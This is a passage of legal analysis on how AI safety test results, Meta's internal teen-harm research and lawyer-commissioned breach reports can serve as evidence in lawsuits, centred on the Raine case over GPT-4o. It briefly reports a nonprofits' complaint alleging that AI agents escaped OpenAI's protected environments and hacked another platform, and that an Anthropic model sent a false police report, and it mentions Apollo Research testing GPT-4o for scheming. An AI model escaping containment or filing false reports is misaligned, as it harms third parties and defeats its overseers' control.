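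The 73.5% score is more useful to the Raines because OpenAI ran a better test itself, so their expert doesn't have to speculate about what one would have found. The Raines can argue that, under the duty to test in *Borel*, OpenAI should have run that test in 2024. Testing a model over several rounds of conversation doesn't require exotic technology. But the score does not mean that GPT-4o failed in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm, because companies deliberately choose difficult test prompts.

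The system card alone can't prove what OpenAI knew while Adam was using the product, because the company published the retest four months after he died. The blog post alone can't prove it either, because OpenAI published it on the day the Raines sued. In the post, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. The Raines allege that OpenAI learned this either during the shortened testing or in the months afterwards. If it learned during testing, it released a model that it knew had this flaw. If it learned afterwards, it may have released the model without knowing about the flaw, and the Raines would need to show that it found out before April 2025 and then failed to warn users or repair the model.

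Their allegation about the refusal rule avoids this problem. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI issued new guidelines that required it to give users who raised mental health "a space" to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI also took self-harm off its list of prohibited content, although the model was still supposed not to encourage it. OpenAI wrote and dated these documents, so proving that it made the change doesn't require a test report. Whether OpenAI knew the change was dangerous is a separate question. Some clinicians might also say that a chatbot does more harm by ending a conversation with a suicidal person than by continuing it and referring them to help.

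The Raines call OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a "distraction" from the refusal rule, because ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If the jury agrees, the drop to 73.5% matters less to the case.

Later complaints repeat much of this. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (June 2026) alleges the same week of testing and adds that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, spent a year documenting what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". That could damage Altman as a witness, but it does little to show whether anyone had identified this hazard.

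### Where the outside testers are

The Raines do not name any external tester in the *First Amended Complaint*. They mention "third-party auditors" once, alleging that OpenAI's own rules required such auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI could reply that it rated GPT-4o only a medium risk. The Raines also allege that OpenAI knew of the danger from "outside expert warnings", among other things, but they do not identify the experts or date the warnings.

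OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, describes tests by two outside organizations. METR tested whether the model could complete long tasks without help, and Apollo Research tested whether it was capable of scheming. Neither result would help a jury much in judging how the model responds to a lonely teenager. OpenAI also had more than 100 outside red teamers try the model, and their notes are more likely to contain useful evidence. If one of them reported before the launch that GPT-4o gave dangerous answers after a long conversation, that report would fill the largest gap in the Raines' case.

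The Raines are asking the court to make OpenAI submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If the court ordered the audits, each one would produce a new written finding that later plaintiffs could request.

### The records that could settle the question

In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, the plaintiffs' lawyers predict terabytes of electronic records and sworn interviews with at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), a commentary, predicts that the lawyers will seek internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about product plans. A judge may narrow what OpenAI has to hand over.

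The February order paused all the cases until a coordination judge took over, and in the meantime it barred motions about discovery and further challenges to the complaints. It did not give the families any of these records, but the two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over document requests they had already exchanged. OpenAI had supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, a plaintiff in another of the cases, had opposed it. Coordination meant that the Raines, who had filed first, had to wait for newer cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that, as of 1 December 2026, the families were still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

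The most valuable document for showing what OpenAI knew would be a test result from before April 2025 that shows GPT-4o's safeguards failing in long conversations. The Raines also allege that internal reports showed a sharp rise after May 2024 in conversations involving mental health crises. They allege this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they have reason to suspect are true but cannot yet prove.

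### Whether a chatbot is a product

The strict liability claims depend on ChatGPT being a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review.

The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product because her claims concerned specific design features. Garcia could also proceed against Google over its role in developing the technology, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case or an appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling does not bind California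 judges, though they may find it persuasive.

The ruling goes against the prediction by van der Merwe and colleagues that most courts would not count software as a product. But a plaintiff must still connect the injury to a feature, such as memory or a weak safeguard, and not merely to the chatbot's words. A test that isolates the feature can help. The 73.5% result, for instance, is evidence of how the safeguards behave over many messages.

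If a California judge agrees with OpenAI that ChatGPT is a service, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence. Test records would then matter more, because what the company knew is relevant to negligence but not to the consumer expectations test for design defects.

### Knowing the hazard and knowing the user

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI said that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also pleaded that he had misused the product in ways it could not foresee. The first three points are mainly about causation, and OpenAI could win on them even if it knew everything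 the Raines allege it did. An early test report would do the most damage to its claim that the misuse was unforeseeable.

A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

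National Law Review overstated the case in May when it declared that "We couldn't have known" was no longer a winnable argument because harms of this kind are now well documented. That may be true of the general hazard that chatbots sometimes encourage violent or suicidal people, but OpenAI's argument in Florida concerns one man's intentions, which documentation about chatbots in general would not reveal.

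The knowledge a plaintiff must prove depends on the claim. For defective design and ordinary failure to warn users, it is enough that the developer knew of the general hazard. Richard Grimshaw, for example, didn't have to prove that Ford knew he would be in the Pinto. But the family of one Florida State victim has also sued for negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person when the supplier knows, or should know, that the person is likely to do harm with it. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. An external test report can't give a developer that knowledge about a user, because testers study the model, not the people who use it.

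The same problem arises when a victim says the company should have alerted someone. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens another person may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. A therapist has heard the threat, but OpenAI's staff may never have read the gunman's messages.

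The Raines have a stronger argument that the developer knew of the danger. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored 181 of Adam's messages as more than 50% likely to involve self-harm and 23 as more than 90% likely, and that the system had recorded his age. Courts have not settled whether a company counts as knowing a score that no employee saw. The defence could also cite the software's self-harm score of zero for Adam's last photograph, which showed the means he used.

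An external finding could still help connect the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose a tester tells a developer that the developer's software flags suicidal users accurately but that the chatbot responds to them as before. The developer now knows that these users exist and that it has a way to find them, even though it doesn't know who they are. That makes it easier to argue that a careful company would have looked. The argument is stronger in Adam's case, with hundreds of flagged messages, than in the case of an attacker who said nothing alarming until the end.

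In another San Francisco case, a woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account blocked until a further hearing in May. OpenAI had already suspended the account. Once his alleged victim had named him in the lawsuit, the company could hardly claim not to know about him.

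### The murder-suicide cases

Two cases over the same deaths show how plaintiffs with different problems can use the same records. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to allegations reported in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court, and its case is now part of the coordinated proceeding. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court in San Francisco, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

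Soelberg was a user, so his estate can argue that OpenAI should have warned him and that the design was unsafe for people like him. The suit for the estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, concerns a user killing someone else, so it raises the questions of whether OpenAI owed her a duty and what it knew of his intentions. A test report showing that GPT-4o reinforced paranoid beliefs would help both suits establish the general hazard, but it would be weaker evidence that OpenAI should have protected Adams in particular.

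OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the state case covered similar ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Federal judges may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The five-page ruling, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, addresses which court should hear the case, not whether ChatGPT was defective or what OpenAI knew. Because both cases continue, a federal judge and a state judge may each have to rule on access to the same test records, and they could disagree.

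### Suits without an injured plaintiff

Some of the newest suits do not depend on proving how one person was hurt. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued it in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They also cite whistleblowers and allege that OpenAI rushed releases with too little testing. Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. In cases like these, a bad test result is most useful to the plaintiffs if the company already had it when it told parents that the product was safe.

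On 12 November, the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. The nonprofits want to stop the companies from developing advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the UCL, a court can order a company to stop such a practice or return money it took, but it cannot award damages.

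*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also cites a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover.

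These statements vary a lot as evidence. Amodei's 25% is a prediction about the future of AI, not a finding about any model. The investor document is more formal, but companies list every serious risk they can think of in such documents because securities law punishes them for leaving one out. The incidents are the strongest evidence because they concern what particular systems did. In these opening pages, the groups say "independent experts" support them but name no external tester. A finding like the Zero Energy result would arguably serve them better than most of the quotations, because it describes what one model can do and how often it succeeded.

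The groups must show a loss of their own, but not that anyone was physically injured. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property because of the practice being challenged. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time and other resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission. The cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count, so each group would have to show what else it spent in response to the developers' conduct.

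Next, they must prove a prohibited practice, which they could do in three ways:

- **Unlawful.** The practice breaks some other law. The groups allege that the companies' systems are "already autonomously breaking the law". But California's main computer crime statute covers people who *knowingly* access a system without permission, and it is unclear how that applies to a company whose software did so unprompted. The UCL itself does not require knowledge, but a plaintiff who borrows a statute like this one has to prove it.
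- **Unfair.** California courts disagree on the test in consumer cases. In one version, the judge weighs the harm against the usefulness of the practice, much as in the Hand formula. Test findings could supply evidence about the harm, and the defendants would point to more than a billion people who use AI.
- **Fraudulent.** The practice is likely to deceive the public. This fits poorly with the groups' own case, because they say that the defendants "have been frank" about the danger.

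Plaintiffs must also persuade a judge that an injunction is the right remedy. A California appeals court held in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001) that judges may decline UCL claims that would require them to decide complicated questions of economic policy. A judge could well refuse on that ground to order a company to stop developing frontier AI. A narrower order, such as one forbidding tests with live internet access until an outside reviewer has checked the containment, would be easier to defend and would give written findings a clear role.

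California gives a defendant 30 days from receiving a complaint to respond, so the five developers' formal replies were due in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. Their easiest argument is probably that the groups lack standing, since a judge can dismiss the suit on that ground without deciding whether the technology is dangerous.

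## Meta's research on harm to young users in court

None of the AI cases above has reached a verdict, but two juries have ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in cases where its own research on teenagers was part of the evidence. The lawsuits also led to a dispute over whether Meta's lawyers told researchers to weaken their work. That dispute is some of the most direct evidence of how company lawyers behave when research may end up in court.

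### What the studies found

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, had copied before she left. On a 2019 slide, the company's researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." This overstated the result, because the figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. The company replied that most of these girls said Instagram helped or made no difference, and that some of the work relied on only 40 teenagers.

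More research came out through the courts. Since October 2022 a federal court in Northern California has been handling a large group of suits against social media companies by families, school districts and states. A brief that plaintiffs filed there became public in November 2025 and described several unpublished studies. The main studies from all these sources are:

| Study | How it became public | What it measured | Result |
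|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic use survey, 2018 | Plaintiffs' brief, 2025 | Signs of compulsive use among 20,000 US Facebook users | 55% mild, 3.1% severe |
| Teen body image research, 2019–20 | Haugen's leak, 2021 | Teenagers' own views of Instagram's effect | 32% of girls who felt bad about their bodies said it made them feel worse |
| Project Mercury, 2020 | Plaintiffs' brief, 2025 | Mood after a week without Facebook | Less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison |
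| Survey of bad experiences, 2021 | States' lawsuit and Senate testimony, 2023 | What Instagram users recalled from the past seven days | 13% of under-16s had received unwanted sexual advances |
| MYST | Los Angeles trial, 2026 | Survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents | Parental supervision had little connection with compulsive use |

Project Mercury is the most useful study for plaintiffs because it tested what changed when people stopped using the product, whereas the surveys recorded what people said about themselves. Meta ended the project, and its spokesman said the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would feel better after leaving it. The objection is fair, since participants knew they had stopped using Facebook. But a plaintiff can cite the duty to test in *Borel* and argue that a company with a worrying result and a flawed method should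 have run a better study.

In negligence cases, plaintiffs use the research to help show that Meta knew of a risk and should have reduced it or warned people. In consumer protection cases, they compare the research with what the company told the public. For example, the plaintiffs' brief alleges that when Meta published the 2018 survey, it gave the 3.1% figure but left out the 55%. It also alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify harm to teenage girls, despite Project Mercury. This second comparison is weaker because the Mercury result concerned people who left Facebook, not teenage girls in particular.

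### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or KGM, had joined Instagram at nine. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she testified she became addicted to social media as a child. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023, so the trial was about negligence, including failure to warn, and what the companies knew mattered a great deal. Jurors heard about MYST and about an internal estimate that more than 4 million children under 13 were on Instagram in 2015.

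On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for Kaley's depression and anxiety. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reported that it awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. The jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with Kaley on every question about negligence and warnings, and two sided with the companies. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

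The companies asked Kuhl for a new trial, and she refused on 9 June. She found ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). She also rejected their defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Google had already said it planned to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The jury did not have to say which evidence persuaded it, so we can't tell from the verdict how much the research mattered.

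New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children in general rather than to one injured person. The state alleged that Meta's design and deceptive statements exposed children to sexual exploitation. Its complaint cited a 2021 internal estimate that 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on the company's platforms. In March 2026, after a nearly seven-week trial, a Santa Fe jury took less than a day to find that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. The jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties, Tech Policy Press reported.

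A judge then heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury. In August he found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a teenage mental health crisis and ordered the company to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services, according to Ortutay and Yu (2026). This brought the total from both decisions to $942 million. Meta said it would appeal both.

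The difference between $6 million and $942 million is partly due to who was suing. Kaley had to connect the product to her own depression, while New Mexico could seek penalties for misleading the public, which only required comparing what Meta said with what it knew.

Another trial, in a case brought by a group of states, began in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. In her opening statement for the states, California's Megan O'Neill said that Meta hooks young users, holds them, harvests their data and then hides the truth, according to Michigan Public (2026). Eight days later Meta agreed to settle with 51 states and territories, though New Mexico did not join. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its competitors adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. The settlement ended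 the trial before the jury could decide what Meta had known.

### What Meta's lawyers are said to have advised

The District of Columbia had also sued Meta for misleading consumers. The documents Meta handed over in discovery included four in which its researchers discussed advice from company lawyers. The District pointed them out, and Meta took them back, claiming attorney-client privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams read all four privately and described them in D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion* on 23 October 2025.

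In two of the documents, researchers passed on advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenage mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block," "limit" and "update" their research. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already a defendant in the federal litigation. They are researchers' accounts of the advice, but Meta did not dispute their accuracy.

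Privilege would normally keep such advice secret. The *crime-fraud exception* removes that protection when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Courts in the District also apply the exception to other serious misconduct that undermines the legal process. There, the party that wants the documents must show probable cause that the client consulted the lawyer for help with such conduct and that the advice was misused. Probable cause is a low standard, well short of proof of wrongdoing.

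Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up privilege through its public statements and its researchers' testimony. But she held that the crime-fraud exception applied because there was probable cause to believe Meta had "sought and heeded" advice to obscure its potential liability. She added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

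### Three courts and the same four documents

On 5 January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* that she said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages. Within ten days, two other judges had reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents.

One was Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in the federal litigation. He found no spoliation, meaning that nobody had destroyed or irreversibly altered evidence. Meta had kept the earlier drafts, including versions of the MYST study from before the lawyers' advice. According to *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026), Kang found that staff had discussed changing part of the MYST proposal but had not kept the changes. They did alter the presentation to executives. Kang left the legal advice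 privileged and ordered Meta to hand over the drafts so that the plaintiffs could compare them. He warned that he might rule differently if the drafts turned out not to exist.

The other judge, Kuhl in Los Angeles, held that a lawyer's advice on what direction future research should take, how to characterise it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs could tell the jury that Meta had changed a study or kept it private, but not what its lawyers had advised.

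Meta then asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders. Two trade groups supported Meta in the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that almost any advice about legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove, so a rule against "obfuscating" liability could remove privilege from routine legal work. For example, lawyers often warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*.

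The groups have a point about the word "obfuscate". A lawyer who corrects the "one in three teen girls" slide by specifying which girls it describes would make the research more accurate and less damaging in court. Telling researchers to delete an accurate passage because an investigator might read it is much harder to defend.

The appeals court refused to intervene on 16 July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), it would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out Williams's conclusion, so its refusal is not a finding that she was right. The District joined the settlement the following month, so a court will probably never decide in that case whether Meta's lawyers helped the company commit misconduct.

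Kang's solution gives plaintiffs most of what they need to prove what a company knew. If a researcher wrote down a hazard and a lawyer had it removed, the earlier draft still proves that the researcher knew about it. But plaintiffs lose access to the reason for the change, which could matter a lot for punitive damages.

His solution does not help with studies that a lawyer stopped at the proposal stage, because they have no results to compare. Under Kuhl's ruling, the advice to stop them would also be privileged. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided in Oakland, took a view less favorable to Meta. She said in August that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are unprotected business advice, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She explained that federal courts in the region look at the primary purpose of a communication,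 while California's courts apply a different standard. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California court. Kuhl's ruling does not bind the judge there, but OpenAI's lawyers would cite it if the families asked why the company had not run a particular test.

The dispute over Meta's privilege claims continued after the settlement. In September Meta had to recheck its claims over 300 documents, after plaintiffs' lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse". Their evidence included Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

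### The virtual-reality allegations

In September 2025 current and former employees gave Congress documents and made similar allegations about Meta's virtual-reality division, saying that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. The Washington Post reported that Meta had changed its rules on sensitive research about six weeks after Haugen's leak. Under the new rules, researchers could involve lawyers, so that privilege might cover the work, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

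Sattizahn repeated his account in court in 2026. According to MLex (2026), he told the New Mexico jury that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" and had the final word. In August he told the jury in Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta that the company had asked him, while he was in Germany, to erase families' survey answers about the sexual exploitation of children.

Meta denied that it suppressed research. A spokeswoman said the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that the company had approved nearly 180 virtual-reality studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022. Meta said of the deleted data that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The law does require this, but whether it explains the German deletion depends on what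 the families had agreed to.

Gonzalez Rogers was cautious about Sattizahn as a witness. She pointed out that he was not a senior employee and questioned whether research on headsets was very relevant to Instagram. She would let him describe particular changes to his research, but not make accusations about Meta's whole process. His testimony is good evidence of what happened to his own projects, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the company.

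### Whether Meta did less research

No one has published a count of Meta's studies of harm before and after the leak, so there is nothing to compare the figure of 180 studies with. That figure also leaves out any proposals that lawyers refused or that researchers never made. Meta was still willing to study harm while the lawsuits were under way. In the 2023–24 school year, its researchers surveyed 1,149 teenagers about Instagram. Reuters reported that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers saw if they often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3% for the others. The researchers could not tell whether the content caused the feelings.

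The better-supported conclusion is that Meta changed how it did sensitive research. Lawyers became more involved, and some researchers wrote more cautiously.

Publicity best fits the timing of the new rules, which reportedly came within weeks of the leak and almost a year before the federal court began handling the suits together. Legal risk is the reason that appears in the four documents. The two are hard to separate, since the news stories prompted the states' investigation. Cost may have played a part too, since Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022, three days before the date of the earliest document. But saving money does not explain why a lawyer would want a sentence removed from a proposal. The leak cannot explain why Meta ended Project Mercury, because that happened before Haugen left.

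### How external AI testing differs

Meta's employees wrote most of these findings, so plaintiffs avoid many of the hearsay problems that a UK AISI report would raise and don't have to prove that Meta received the findings. But a company's lawyers have less power over an outside tester's report than Meta's lawyers had over its staff's slides, which they could tell staff to change. OpenAI's lawyers can't give that instruction to a British government institute, although a contract may give a developer some influence over a private tester.

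Meta mostly asked people what had happened to them while using a product already on the market, whereas external testers mostly record what a model does when they try to make it misbehave, often before release. External test results are easier to repeat and can prove that a developer knew of a problem earlier, but they rarely show that anyone was hurt. The nearest AI equivalent to Meta's surveys is a developer's study of its own users. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. An outside tester would have needed access to the company's data to produce that figure.

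Who controls publication may matter most to a jury. Meta decided whether to publish its studies, which let the states argue that it had hidden the truth. When UK AISI puts a result on its website, that proves the developer had a warning but makes it much harder to accuse the developer of concealment. A developer that receives an unpublished report from a private tester is in a position closer to Meta's.

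Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have wide access to Meta and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). If the auditor finds that a safety feature does not work, it can tell the states without approval from Meta's lawyers.

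## Security-breach reports commissioned through lawyers

Companies that discover a hacker in their systems usually pay outside experts to find out what went wrong. They often have a law firm hire those experts, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report from anyone who sues. An AI developer could also commission an external test through a law firm. But judges have ordered several hacked companies to hand over their reports, and many lawyers have responded by telling the experts not to write one.

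### Capital One and the Mandiant report

In March 2019 a hacker broke into the systems of Capital One, a large American bank, and stole the personal data of about 100 million customers. The bank discovered the breach in July and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day. On 24 July the bank and the law firm signed an agreement with Mandiant, a cybersecurity company. Mandiant was to investigate under Debevoise's direction and report to the law firm instead of the bank. *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* (2020), a client note from another law firm, Faegre Drinker, observed that this arrangement appeared to be standard practice.

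However, Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia noted in *In re Capital One* (2020) that the bank had retained Mandiant since 2015 so it could respond quickly to a breach. Their January 2019 terms covered the same work as the new agreement. Capital One first paid for the investigation from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense. It then paid from its cybersecurity budget and later relabelled those payments as legal expenses.

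Mandiant finished its report on 4 September 2019. Its readers included the bank's lawyers and board, but also about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

Customers sued and asked for the report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection. A magistrate judge, John Anderson, ordered the bank to hand it over on 26 May 2020, and Trenga upheld the order a month later. Both judges applied a test with two parts, and the company had to satisfy both:

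1. When the expert wrote the report, a lawsuit was a real likelihood and not just a possibility.
2. Without the prospect of a lawsuit, the expert would not have written essentially the same report.

Capital One easily met the first part because a breach exposing the data of 100 million people was likely to lead to lawsuits. It failed the second because Mandiant had promised the same services before and after the lawyers became involved. The bank argued that an ordinary business report would have focused on repairs, but it lacked the evidence to prove this. The report's wide distribution also suggested that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons.

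Capital One warned that the ruling would push companies either to stop keeping a security firm on retainer or to hire an unfamiliar one after a breach. Trenga answered that companies could protect a report by using a different firm, a different team or a different scope of work. The bank later settled the customers' lawsuit for $190 million.

### Clark Hill and Rutter's

The retailer Target had already done what Trenga suggested. After its 2013 breach it ran two investigations, one to learn what had happened and another to inform its lawyers, and in 2015 a federal judge in Minnesota protected most of the second from disclosure. The law firm Clark Hill claimed to have done the same after hackers attacked it in September 2017. Confidential information about one of its clients, the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui, had become public, and he sued the firm.

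In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021), Judge James Boasberg did not accept Clark Hill's claim that there had been two investigations, one by its usual security vendor, eSentire, for business purposes, and one by the consultants Duff & Phelps, whom outside lawyers had hired to help them prepare for litigation. The record of eSentire's work stopped two days after the attack began, just as Duff & Phelps arrived, and nothing showed that eSentire had produced any findings. Clark Hill had also refused to explain the attack in its written answers to Guo, saying that everything it understood came from its lawyers and their consultants. Boasberg treated that answer as evidence of a single investigation.

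Boasberg also rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege, which Trenga had not needed to consider. He found that Clark Hill had wanted Duff & Phelps's cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice. The report contained pages of recommendations for improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes a July 2021 ruling on a breach report for Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores in Pennsylvania. The judge doubted that Rutter's met the first part of the test, expecting a lawsuit, because its contract with the investigators suggested that its lawyers did not yet know whether anyone had broken into its systems. The investigators also worked alongside the chain's IT staff and sent their report straight to the company, which weakened the claim to attorney-client privilege.

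The Rutter's ruling is probably the worst of the three for AI developers, because a developer tests a model before release, when it has not yet hurt anyone, to find out whether it has a dangerous flaw.

These trial-court decisions do not bind other judges, and some companies have won. In 2017 a federal judge in California protected Mandiant's report on a breach at the credit bureau Experian, partly because Experian's incident-response team had not received the full version. Companies that want this protection therefore have a reason to keep the full report from the employees best placed to use it.

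### How privilege would apply to an AI test

Suppose a developer's outside law firm hires a red team two months before release. The team reports that the model's safeguards fail in long conversations. The developer releases the model anyway, and an injured user asks for the report.

A judge considering attorney-client privilege would first ask why the developer wanted the test. If the developer needed the result to decide whether to release or repair the model, the test served a mainly business purpose. The health insurer Premera lost on these grounds when it tried to withhold security audits from 2013 and 2014, before its breach. The judge called the audits "normal business functions" and held that putting a lawyer in charge did not change that, according to Schwarcz and colleagues. The restaurant chain Arby's had more success because it had hired a consultant solely to help its lawyer work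 out whether it complied with payment-card security rules.

The developer would also have to explain why the privilege covers a red team, whose members are not lawyers. The usual authority is *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's finances, much as a translator would. But the privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's, and a developer usually wants the red team's own opinion of the model.

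Tests run before a model's release are unlikely to get work-product protection, for the reason Rutter's lost. The developer has a better claim if people are already suing it over the same model and its lawyers order a test to prepare the defence, but it must still show that it would not have run much the same test anyway. Plaintiffs can overcome the protection by proving that they have a substantial need for the material and no practical way to get an equivalent. Victims of data breaches seldom manage this because they can get the company's computer logs. Someone hurt by a model that the developer has since withdrawn has a stronger argument, because nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

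California courts may protect more than the federal judges in these cases did. In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court looked at the dominant purpose of the lawyer-client relationship rather than of each document, and held that a judge generally can't require a document to be disclosed for review to decide whether it is privileged. The state's work-product rule also covers what lawyers write when no lawsuit is expected. A developer in the coordinated ChatGPT cases would rely on both rules, though neither makes a red team's ordinary safety test legal advice.

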